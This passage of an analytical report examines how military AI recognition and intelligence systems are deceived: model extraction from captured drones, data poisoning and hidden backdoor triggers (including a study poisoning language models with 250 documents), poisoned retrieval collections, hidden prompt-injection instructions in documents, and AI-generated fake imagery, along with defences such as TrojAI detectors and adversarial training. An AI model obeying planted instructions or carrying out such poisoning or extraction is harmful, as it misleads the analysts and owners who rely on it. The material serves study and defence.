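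For planned choices such as routes, much of this conflict disappears, because the commander can have information that the enemy lacks. Headquarters can approve two routes, draw one at random shortly before launch and tell friendly units. Friendly units then know which route the drone will take, while the enemy can only guess, even if it knows the odds. The result of the draw has to stay secret. If a program generates its "random" choices from a fixed starting number, an enemy that captures a copy could predict them.

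Choices the drone makes in flight are harder to handle, because a jammed link may prevent it from reporting them. It is safest to let the drone vary its path, timing and search pattern only within fixed limits on where it may go and what it may attack.

Those limits remain predictable, and an enemy may be able to exploit some of them. In Iran's account of the 2011 capture, the drone's rule for a lost link gave Iran a chance to mislead it. If the drone ignored that rule at random, the enemy could not be certain how it would respond, but it would sometimes fly on uncontrolled when its owner expected it home. A better remedy is to make the predictable response less useful to the enemy. For example, the drone could fly home on inertial and camera navigation whenever it lost its link, so that jamming the link would not leave it dependent on satellite signals. Similarly, a camera drone with an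 independent distance sensor and a firm minimum distance would be as predictable as the ones FlyTrap drew in, but the person under the umbrella would have much less to exploit.

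## Captured models, poisoned training data and compromised suppliers

A drone that recognizes targets by itself must carry its recognition model on board, so an enemy who recovers the drone after a crash can obtain the model. An enemy can also corrupt the data or software that developers use to build the model.

### What a crashed drone can reveal

The chips are the easiest part to study. Their markings show who made them and often when, which helps investigators trace suppliers. The firmware, the device's stored code, contains the rules around the model, such as the score threshold and what the drone does when it loses its link. The weights are the model itself, and an enemy who has them can compute a white-box attack. The drone may also store terrain images and a list of targets.

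Encryption prevents an investigator from reading these files off the storage chip without the key. But the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a drone that can start by itself must carry its own key. Designers can put the key in tamper-resistant circuits, or have the crew load it before launch into memory that is erased when the power fails. But if a captured drone still runs, encryption does not prevent the enemy from showing it pictures and recording how it responds.

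### Captured drones in Ukraine

The most detailed public case involves the Molniya, a Russian strike drone. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya from a group of about six exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found that they carried the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted. Experts could view the terrain pictures the drone used to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of target it had learned to recognize.

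These included parts of petrol stations, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone was probably heading for propane tanks but failed to get around a nearby building.

The evidence for the hardware is good, since reporters photographed the modules in two wrecked drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Only the Ukrainian side has provided evidence for the code. None of these accounts mentions the model's weights or an attack computed from them, but the list of targets would be useful without either. Defenders who know that a drone looks for propane tanks can cover the real ones or set out dummies, and the terrain pictures show which landmarks its navigation depends on.

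A chip alone reveals much less. In June 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported that the V2U, another Russian strike drone, used a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin. Ukrainian intelligence said that the drone could find and choose targets by itself. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, it has a single GPS module and a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and presumably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs. But TechRadar found no independent confirmation of the V2U's AI, and Calibre Defence notes that Western companies such as Helsing and Skydio also use Jetson computers. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the missile's chip "may indicate" the use of AI.

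Russia says it has examined the Hornet, the American drone that attacks its supply trucks. All the public claims come from Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone centre. Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reports him saying in October 2026 that the Hornet used preset algorithms for navigation and recognition instead of "smart AI". This does not rule out a neural network, since a trained model's weights are also fixed before the flight. Sputnik Brasil's *'Confunde caminhões com ônibus'* (2026), from Russian state media, reports him saying that the drone confuses trucks with buses.

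Vesti.ru's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (2026) reports that he went further in December, claiming that engineers had used neural networks to help break into a Hornet's computer, then made it fly simulated missions until they understood how it worked. He said this gave them access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian army used. Kuzyakin was speaking to Russian state media in wartime and had reasons to belittle the drone and exaggerate his team's success, so his claim is weak evidence without technical details.

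### Copying a model from its outputs

Engineers who could not read the weights could still learn from simulated flights by feeding the drone's software any number of artificial images and recording its outputs. *Understanding Adversarial AI* (Arif, 2025) lists this kind of extraction by repeated queries as a threat to military models, alongside poisoning and evasion.

Extraction is simplest with a linear model. If the attacker sets every input to zero, the output is the constant the model adds to its weighted total. If the attacker then sets one input to 1, the output changes by that input's weight. An attacker can therefore recover the constant and all the weights of a model with 1,000 inputs in 1,001 queries.

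A neural network is too complicated to solve in this way, so the attacker trains a new model to imitate it. The attacker collects unlabelled pictures, runs them through the captured system and uses its answers as the labels. If the captured model gives label *i* a confidence of *p*ᵢ and the copy gives it *q*ᵢ, training minimizes

−(*p*₁ log *q*₁ + *p*₂ log *q*₂ + …)

averaged over the pictures. This is lowest when the copy gives the same confidences as the original. The copy learns the original's mistakes along with its correct answers, which is useful to someone looking for more mistakes. Full confidences also teach it more than bare labels do. An answer of 94 per cent truck, 5 per cent car and 1 per cent tank shows that the model considers the object more like a car than a tank.

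Extracting a model is much harder without captured hardware. A truck crew under a drone learns at most whether the drone attacked. A few hundred such observations could show that a certain kind of netting helps, but they would not be enough to train a copy of the drone's model.

### How much the stolen knowledge is worth

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the target model. They trained a small network to sort pictures into ten everyday categories, and it was right 73 per cent of the time. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying how much the attacker knew. An attacker without the weights trained a stand-in model and used it to compute the changes to the pictures.

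| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 65 | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 63 | 10% |
| The design only | 58 | 15% |
| The training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither data nor design | 55 | 18% |

The attacker who knew nothing about the model did 85 per cent as much damage as the one who had its weights. Keeping the model secret would have preserved ten percentage points of accuracy, too few to make it usable. On this evidence, losing a drone to the enemy adds less risk than an army might fear, because much of the risk exists even if no drone is captured.

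But this was a simple test. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, and good networks now classify more than 99 per cent of them correctly. The attacker could also change every pixel. The attacker's training pictures may have been unrealistically similar to the defender's, although blurring them reduced the damage by only two points. Zhang and colleagues warned that results would vary and advised the Pentagon to repeat the test on models in use.

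Knowing the model probably matters more when an attacker has to print a pattern and put it on an object. The clothing patterns that Yan and colleagues computed worked far better against some detectors than others. An army with a captured model could test beforehand how well a pattern would work against it. It could also test nets, paint and dummies and choose the cheapest one that worked.

The owner can make stolen weights less useful by changing the model. Zhang and colleagues tested one way of doing this, which they call shelved models. The owner splits the training data, trains a separate model on each part and keeps the spares for use after a theft. With three models, each was 10 to 12 per cent accurate under attack by someone who knew nothing about it, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. The single model's accuracy would fall to 8 per cent if an enemy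 stole its weights. If the shelved models are taken to be 11 per cent accurate, splitting the data gives higher accuracy on average only when the chance of theft is above about 70 per cent, because 8 × 0.7 + 18 × 0.3 = 11.

### Whether AI makes reverse engineering cheaper

Firmware is hard to read because developers convert their source code into machine instructions, which removes the names and comments that explain it. Turning the instructions back into readable code used to take skilled people a long time. 404 Media reported that by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, a job that had taken teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because they can automatically check the rebuilt program against the original.

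The claim that the same methods work on weapons is an inference rather than a reported result. Captured firmware is also a finished program, so engineers could check a reconstruction in the same way. But they would first have to get past any encryption, and a weapon may use unusual hardware with no public documentation. Rebuilding the code would not explain the model's weights, which are millions of numbers with no source code. AI would help most with the rules around the model, such as when the drone turns back or ignores a satellite position. This could shorten the time between a crash and a countermeasure, so owners would have to change those rules more often.

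### Mislabelled data and hidden triggers

An attacker who cannot steal a model may be able to corrupt it during training. The crudest way to poison training data is to mislabel pictures. If someone marks a fifth of the trucks in a training set as buses, the model will give real trucks lower scores. The developer would probably notice, because the model would also do worse on correctly labelled test pictures.

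A backdoor is harder to notice. Suppose the attacker adds two white bars to the roofs of a few trucks in the training pictures and labels only those trucks as buses. The model can learn to treat the bars as a sign of a bus while still recognising trucks without them. The attacker later paints the bars on its own trucks so that the model classifies them as buses. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, describes a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. A backdoor could make it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. A trigger that is common in ordinary use would cause odd mistakes that reveal the backdoor.

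Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because the test pictures seldom contain the trigger. If a share *τ* of the test pictures contains it, the measured accuracy is

(1 − *τ*) · *A* + *τ* · *B*

where *A* is the accuracy without the trigger and *B* the accuracy with it. In a set of 10,000 test pictures with no white bars, *τ* is zero and the poisoned model can score as well as a clean one. Even if five trucks happened to have the bars, the measured accuracy could fall by no more than 0.05 percentage points. Using more test pictures of the same kind would not help. If the attacker also labelled the test pictures, the test might even count the model's mistakes as correct answers.

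Some triggers work better than others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier in which competition organizers had planted 16 backdoors. Small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face, set off the wrong label 92 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 18 to 43 per cent for everyday objects such as a fork or a chair. Military attackers would want a trigger that a distant camera can see. They could choose a large, plain mark and train the model to respond to it, which would give them an advantage over someone computing an adversarial patch for a finished model.

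### How few poisoned examples are enough

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

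Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned finished models (trained them further for a particular purpose). Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

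Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and did not test whether those planted in early training would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They also did not test image models, so the figure of 250 cannot be applied to a truck detector.

If a similar rule held for pictures, large collections would be at greater risk, mainly because people could not check them. Suppose a collection contains 250 poisoned pictures and reviewers inspect 1,000 pictures at random. They will almost certainly come across a poisoned one if the collection has 20,000 pictures, but the chance falls to 22 per cent with a million and to 0.25 per cent with 100 million. Reviewers might also fail to recognize a poisoned picture. Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which each altered picture looks normal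 and has the correct label.

### What TrojAI found

IARPA's TrojAI programme tried to find backdoors in finished models, because buyers often cannot inspect the training data. From 2020, research teams built detectors, and independent testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes two main methods.

*Weight analysis* looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor can be hard to see in large models. *Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, a program searches for a small change that makes the model give that label to many pictures. If one label requires a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes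 far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

Both methods have trouble with clean models that have learned shortcuts, as Shaya's radar networks did with terrain. A detector can mistake a shortcut for a planted trigger, and an enemy who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a backdoor without having tampered with anything.

Detectors can also miss backdoors that work only some of the time. In one test, four detectors had perfect scores on the official set of language models, but their performance varied widely on 12 others with less reliable triggers, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, detector performance dropped only slightly. An army with hundreds of trucks might accept a trigger that fails often if testers are less likely to find it.

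Even when the owner finds a backdoor, removing it completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. Repairs can make the trigger less effective, but the owner cannot be sure that the model is clean.

### Where a military model could be poisoned

Developers of a military model may start with an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download. They train it further on public images and their own recordings, which they pay contractors to label. Once the model is in service, they update it with pictures from the field.

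| Stage | Who could interfere | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Public images | Someone who controls a website that hosts them | Getting a particular army to use them |
| Contractors' labels | A bribed worker, or a hacker in the contractor's system | Getting past checks by other labellers |
| Open-weight base model | Its developer, or someone who alters the downloaded copy | Making the backdoor survive further training |
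| The developer's own computers | An insider or a hacker | Gaining access |
| Field updates | The enemy in front of the camera | Predicting what the model will learn |

Poisoning public image collections is practical because large ones often consist of links to pictures on many websites. Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy an expired web address and replace the pictures there. Targeting one country's tank detector this way would be difficult, though, because the attacker would not know who would download the pictures or whether later training would weaken their effect.

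Labelling offers a better opportunity, because the workers see the actual military pictures and decide what the model learns from them. Base models are also a plausible route, because a developer who adapts one usually cannot inspect the data it was trained on. Reese and colleagues cite early work in which a backdoor in an image classifier survived when others retrained it for a new task. Checking where data and models came from reduces these risks, but it cannot rule out a malicious insider at a trusted supplier.

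Field updates are the only stage the enemy can attack without access to any computer. Suppose an army paints the same mark on all its dummy launchers and lets the other side discover that they are fake. The other side's analysts correctly label the pictures as dummies, and the next model may learn that the mark means "dummy". The army then paints the mark on its real launchers. The effect would resemble a planted backdoor, even though every label was correct. The trick might fail if the developers used too few of the pictures or the model learned to recognize the dummies by their shape instead.

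Nobody has publicly confirmed that an enemy poisoned a military model. In January 2026 Reese and colleagues reported that hidden triggers were not yet appearing in real attacks, and that their detectors had found no coordinated attack among the models they examined in public repositories. They did describe models that run harmful code on the user's computer, but that is an ordinary cyber attack. An army that discovered a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret, and might struggle to prove sabotage because ordinary training data can cause a similar fault.

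## False data and generated content aimed at intelligence analysts

An enemy can also mislead an intelligence system without touching its models, by planting false items in the material it analyses. Armies collect more images, ship and aircraft tracks, social media posts and intercepted messages than people can review, so software sorts them first. Recognition models mark objects in the images, and other programs transcribe and translate speech and pick out names, places and times. A matching program links items that seem to concern the same ship, unit or event. A ranking program moves the most important items to the top, and a language model may summarise them.

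An analyst may see one page drawn from 100,000 items. A deceiver can try to get a false item onto that page or keep a true one off it. In targeting, language models have already raised Project Maven's output faster than people's ability to cross-check it.

### One false item, several reports

Suppose someone uploads a false track of a destroyer to a public ship-tracking site. A second data service copies the track, a blogger posts a screenshot, and a news site writes about the post. The system now holds four items under four source names, and a program that ranks items higher when sources agree will move the destroyer up the list.

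The correct weight for several reports follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the reports = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃ …

Each *L* is how many times more likely that report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the analyst starts with a 5 per cent chance that the destroyer is there, and each report has an *L* of 5. One report raises the chance to 21 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 87 per cent. If all three reports come from the same upload, the chance should stay at 21 per cent.

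Software can avoid counting one source as several only if each item has a record of where it came from. Finding exact copies of a picture is easy, but an article that describes the picture in new words looks like a new source. A summary that leaves out the sources hides this repetition from the analyst.

False claims circulated this way during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. ISD, a disinformation research organisation, found that they spread from X to national news media, creating a "reinforcing cycle". One claim, that Karachi's port had been destroyed, received two million views in a week. ISD documented the spread among the public and the press, not inside an intelligence service.

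### Warships that were not there

Ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions. Receivers on shore pick up the broadcasts, and websites share them. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how someone running simulated yacht races fed data on invented yachts into one of these sites, which passed it on to other services.

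In February 2021, position broadcasts appeared to show nine Swedish naval ships on manoeuvres in the Baltic. The Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst at Global Fishing Watch, found a pattern that distinguished the false messages from the ships' normal broadcasts, then searched a worldwide database for it. The pattern appeared in stretches of track from nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

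Bergman then compared the tracks of 15 ships from seven countries with satellite images taken at the same time. The images never showed a ship where a suspect track placed it, but always showed one where the same ship's track looked normal. In one radar image, two fishing trawlers 27 and 35 metres long were plainly visible, while a 100-metre American survey ship was missing from its reported position.

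The ships in this case apparently had not broadcast at all, unlike those in the Gulf, where false satellite-navigation signals made real ships report the wrong position. The false positions came only through receivers on shore, not satellites, and one supposedly travelled more than 300 miles to a receiver with a normal range of about 60. Bergman could not establish who had made them or how they entered the data.

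Some of the false ship tracks could have been dangerous. Eleven warships from NATO and allied countries seemed to enter Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea. On 18 and 19 June 2021, false tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing from Odesa to Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed it in port. Four days later the ship passed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it fired warning shots. There is strong evidence that someone forged tracks on a large scale, but no evidence that the forged tracks misled a navy or that the Defender track influenced the Russian response.

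Bergman also found subtly false tracks of oil tankers in several seas by comparing AIS data with satellite radar images, according to Nautilus. He then automated the comparison, which flagged many other vessels, and concluded that software for making false tracks was spreading. Radar is a good check because the forger does not control the satellite, but its coverage is not continuous. The European satellite that Bergman used passes over a given place in Europe about every other day, so a false track lasting a few hours may fall between passes.

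### Altered satellite images

During the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, pro-Pakistan accounts shared a satellite image of India's Adampur airbase with two craters, claiming it showed that Pakistan had destroyed an air-defence battery. France 24 (2025) reported that the image had over a million views and that someone had added the craters. According to ThePrint, open-source analyst Damien Symon exposed a doctored image of Adampur by comparing it with recent ones.

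An unaltered image can also mislead. In another picture, a dark patch around the runway at India's Naliya airbase looked like bomb damage, but Symon found that it was the shadow of a cloud, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Software that looks for edited pixels would not catch this, because the picture was real and only the caption was wrong.

Fakes became more common in the 2026 war on Iran. The Tehran Times, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" images of what it called an American radar in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the first to a February 2025 Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that cars were in identical positions in both images, which were supposed to show different days. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that a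 hidden watermark confirmed that Google's AI had produced at least part of the second image.

Iran had in fact hit the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed the damage. An analyst who discovered the fake and concluded that the base was intact would have been wrong, because exposing a forged picture removes one piece of evidence for a claim but doesn't disprove it.

Forgers also imitated trusted sources. An account on X used the stolen logos of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-intelligence company, to post pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar. The smoke plumes were nearly identical. Several satellite companies had restricted their images during the war to prevent their use in targeting, which left fewer genuine pictures to check the fakes against.

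Tools for making fake satellite images have become very easy to use. In July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that generated satellite images from a typed request, and removed it a day later. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (NPR, 2026) describes how NPR reporters easily made a picture of fires on Kharg Island, the site of Iran's main oil terminal. Investigators check other images against Google Earth's genuine pictures, so a fake based on those pictures will match the real buildings and roads.

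The evidence of effect in both wars is mainly view counts. The Tehran Times post had more than 950,000 views, and Chopra puts the total across social media in the millions. These figures do not show that an analyst believed the image or that a commander acted on it. A country with its own satellites can check an image by taking another. Smaller armies, journalists and software that monitors social media are more exposed because they depend on images that others supply.

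### Text written for machines

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites attract few human readers but published millions of articles in 2024. Several researchers therefore suspect that the network's real purpose is to get its articles into language models, either through training data or when a chatbot searches the web.

Two tests of the effect gave different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots and found that 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites.

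The questions may explain much of the difference. NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to promote, and some of its questions were worded as if the claim were true or asked for an article supporting it. Alyukov and colleagues found that the sites mostly appeared in answers on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. That would limit the effect on major news more than on intelligence work, where an analyst may well ask about a small village or an obscure unit.

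An attacker who can guess an analyst's question may need to plant only a few false texts. Many analysis systems search a document collection and pass the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer from them. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false texts per question to a collection of millions, and the models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The collection's size gave little protection because the search step selected the false texts and left out most of the true ones. But the researchers wrote the texts for specific questions with short factual answers, and newer models may be better at detecting contradictions.

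*Prompt injection* uses instructions instead of false facts. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it analyses as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. If a document contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. A hidden line in a captured file could make the model leave a place name out of its summary or rate the file as unimportant. A person reading the original might not see the line if, for example, it is in white text on a white page.

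People have already tried this method on the review of research papers, a task that resembles intelligence analysis. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. The discovery shows that people will use the method when they expect a machine to read their work, but it does not show how many reviews the instructions changed.

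A planted false report can mislead an analyst even when the software handles it correctly. A hidden instruction works only on the software, and an analyst who finds one learns that somebody was trying to deceive the system. A deceived model that only summarises can omit or distort information, while one that can also search files or assign a drone could do more harm.

### Russian victories on video

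Deceivers can also target their own commanders. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War, describes videos that seem to show Russian soldiers raising flags in places Russia had not captured. According to UNN, the institute identified 35 suspect videos from June to August 2026 and judged with high confidence that 10 were fake.

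The makers included real, recognisable surroundings. Analysts often check a video by matching its buildings and roads to a map, a method called geolocation. A match proves which village is in the background, but not that the soldiers were there. Bern also reports that suspect footage increasingly gets past software that examines pixels, though visible mistakes remain common. In one July video, a soldier near the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz was far too large and then vanished. A week later Russia's defence ministry claimed the village, while Ukraine's general staff said Russian troops were still 10 kilometres away.

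The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 9 November 2026 on the effect inside the Russian command. In October, commanders told Vladimir Putin that they had taken the town of Dobropillia, and the defence ministry published a video of a soldier waving a flag there. Partway through, the flag jumps to a different position on its pole. Ruslan Leviev, who leads an open-source investigation group, said that neither compression nor the camera's sensor could explain the jump. Nearly three weeks after Putin announced the capture, Ukrainian troops still held positions in the town.

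An unnamed person familiar with Putin's thinking told the newspaper that such claims pass upward as boasts, from an officer to a colonel to a general, and so on up to the president. *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories* (McHardy, 2026) gives a longer account, in which the next orders assume that Russia holds the ground, leading to heavy losses. *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a Russian military blogger.

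The evidence that generals showed Putin the AI videos is weaker than some headlines suggested. UNN's summary says only that commanders "probably" passed them to him, and the person quoted describes false claims rising through the ranks, not Putin watching a clip. Better evidence that fakes reached senior officers came in December. The military analyst Rob Lee said that the Russian command had recently removed a regiment's commander in the Dobropillia area, though the dismissal is not confirmed. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) attributes the removal to the use of altered videos as proof of advances.

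AI probably did not create the problem of false reporting. Russian bloggers have long complained of "pretty reports", and two former Kremlin officials said in June that Putin had a false view of the war, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Former top officials say Putin being misled about progress of war* (2026). In September Putin claimed 6,500 square kilometres of gains since the start of the year, while open-source analysts estimated 1,500 at most. A few dozen videos cannot account for that gap, but they gave officers already under pressure to exaggerate an easy way to fabricate proof.

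### What armed forces have requested, tested and used

Armed forces have sought more tools for generating false content than they are known to have used. Biddle (2024), in *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users*, reported that a US special operations command was seeking tools to create convincing fake internet users, with matching faces, backgrounds, video and sound. Such a request shows interest but is not evidence of a working capability.

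Most of the published tests cover a single tool. NPR's reporters showed that a consumer product could make a plausible satellite image, and Zou and colleagues showed that planted text could control a model's answers. Neither test involved trained intelligence analysts with several sources to compare.

Most confirmed wartime uses of generated content have been videos and pictures for a wide audience. On 16 March 2022, pro-Russian hackers put a poor-quality fake of President Volodymyr Zelensky seeming to announce his resignation on a Ukrainian media website, according to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024). In late 2025, AI videos appeared to show Ukrainian soldiers surrendering near Pokrovsk. A researcher quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) said the effect of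 any single video was hard to measure, but repetition might change people's views.

A more ambitious use would be to invent a whole unit. Planners could write a scenario in which a brigade moves to a new sector over three weeks. A simulation would work out where each battalion should be every hour and when it would need fuel. Language models could then write orders, supply requests and complaints that fit the timetable, and synthetic voices could read them over the radio. People did this by hand for the invented army group of 1944. AI would do much of the writing and acting, and could keep thousands of messages consistent. No confirmed case of AI being used this way in war is public.

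### Cheap items and expensive stories

A fake brigade has to produce the signals that a real one would, because the deceiver does not control the enemy's sensors. The enemy can locate a radio transmitter by measuring the direction of its signal from several places, so someone has to drive transmitters to where the brigade is supposed to be and send its messages from there. If the enemy also takes images of the area, there must be vehicles, tracks and heat.

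| Source of information | How a false item gets in | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Public ship tracks | Someone uploads or broadcasts invented positions | Satellite radar, port cameras |
| Satellite images online | Someone posts an altered copy | A new image from the satellite's owner |
| Social media video | Someone posts a generated clip | Visual errors, other footage of the same place |
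| Intercepted radio | The deceiver transmits false messages | The transmitter's location, lack of activity nearby |
| The enemy's own satellites | The deceiver changes the scene or breaks into the system | Another sensor, another day |

Each extra item also creates another chance of contradiction. If a story faces *m* independent checks and passes each with probability *c*, it survives all of them with probability *c*ᵐ. It survives ten checks about 35 per cent of the time if *c* is 90 per cent, and about 90 per cent of the time if *c* is 99 per cent. Improving each item can therefore matter more than producing more of them, and a planner may do better to leave some sources silent.

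Real enemies do not run every check, and they may explain away a contradiction if they already believe the story. Generated content therefore works better when it fills a small gap in a largely true account. The fake damage in Bahrain was on a base that Iran had attacked, and the Russian flags appeared in front of real ruins.

The danger and expense of filming real footage also explain the generated flag videos. According to Ukraine's National Guard, pairs of Russian soldiers sometimes slip into the edge of a village just to film themselves with a flag, and Ukrainian troops then kill them. A generated clip puts no soldiers at risk and costs almost nothing to make. It is less convincing to an enemy whose drones watch the same village, but an officer trying to convince a distant headquarters may not need to fool the enemy.

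### When true reports look false

A large number of fakes can do damage even if analysts catch most of them. In an invented example, a system receives 1,000 genuine reports. An ordinary check accepts 90 per cent of genuine reports and 10 per cent of fakes, while a strict one accepts 50 per cent and 1 per cent.

| Fakes received | Check | Genuine reports accepted | Fakes accepted | Share of accepted reports that are genuine |
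|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary | 900 | 10 | 99% |
| 1,000 | Ordinary | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 10,000 | Ordinary | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10,000 | Strict | 500 | 100 | 83% |

If there are 10,000 fakes, the analysts can either accept more false reports than true ones or discard half of the true ones. The deceiver gains in both cases, even if nobody believes a particular story. This works only if the fakes are cheap to produce, and generative AI helps most by lowering that cost.

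Detection software cannot fully solve the problem. DW used a tool that rated one fake image from the Gulf as 73 per cent likely to be AI-generated, and warned that such tools also flag genuine pictures. Google's watermark identifies images made with Google's AI, but an image without it may still be fake.

Public reactions to the wars with Iran show how distrust can spread to true reports. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, some people dismissed a photograph of a body in rubble as coming from Syria. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers, reported that the photograph was real and came from Tehran. In 2026 an Iranian embassy illustrated the bombing of the girls' school in Minab with an AI-generated picture of a child's bloody backpack. The bombing was real, but a researcher quoted by PolitiFact said that exposing the picture as fake had given "ammunition" to people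 who denied the bombing.

These cases involve the public, and professional analysts have better sources and more training. But analysts have less time for each item as the volume grows. An analyst who has rejected ten generated videos of an advance may also reject an eleventh that is real. An enemy could exploit this by releasing many obviously fake videos of an advance in one sector shortly before attacking there.

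## How recognition systems are defended against deception

The owner of a recognition system can train its model to resist altered inputs, check the model's output against other sensors, and correct the model after an enemy finds a way to deceive it. Researchers have studied training the most, but mainly with tiny digital changes to everyday pictures, so their results are weak evidence of how well a model would perform against nets, snow or dummy vehicles.

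### Training on the worst change

*Adversarial training* makes attacks part of training. For each training picture, a program searches for the change within a set limit that increases the loss most, using the same gradient steps as an attacker. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with the standard form of this contest:

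min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *δ* is the change to the picture *x*, and *ε* is the limit on the size of *δ*. The attacker chooses *δ* to make the loss *L* as large as possible, and the developer chooses *θ* to make that worst-case loss small. If the search for *δ* takes ten gradient steps, training needs about 11 times as much computation as usual.

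Adversarial training also makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Many models add up a large number of weak clues, such as slight differences in texture between trucks and buses. If an attacker can change a clue by more than it normally differs between the two, the clue becomes misleading. During adversarial training, the model learns to ignore such clues, even though they help when nobody is attacking.

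Researchers usually measure this on CIFAR-10, the collection of small images that RAND also used. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) lists an undefended network that classified 94.8 per cent of ordinary images correctly but none under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended models from a public leaderboard with undefended ones. The table gives the most robust model in three of the tests.

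| Test | Largest change (brightness levels) | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Best undefended model on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

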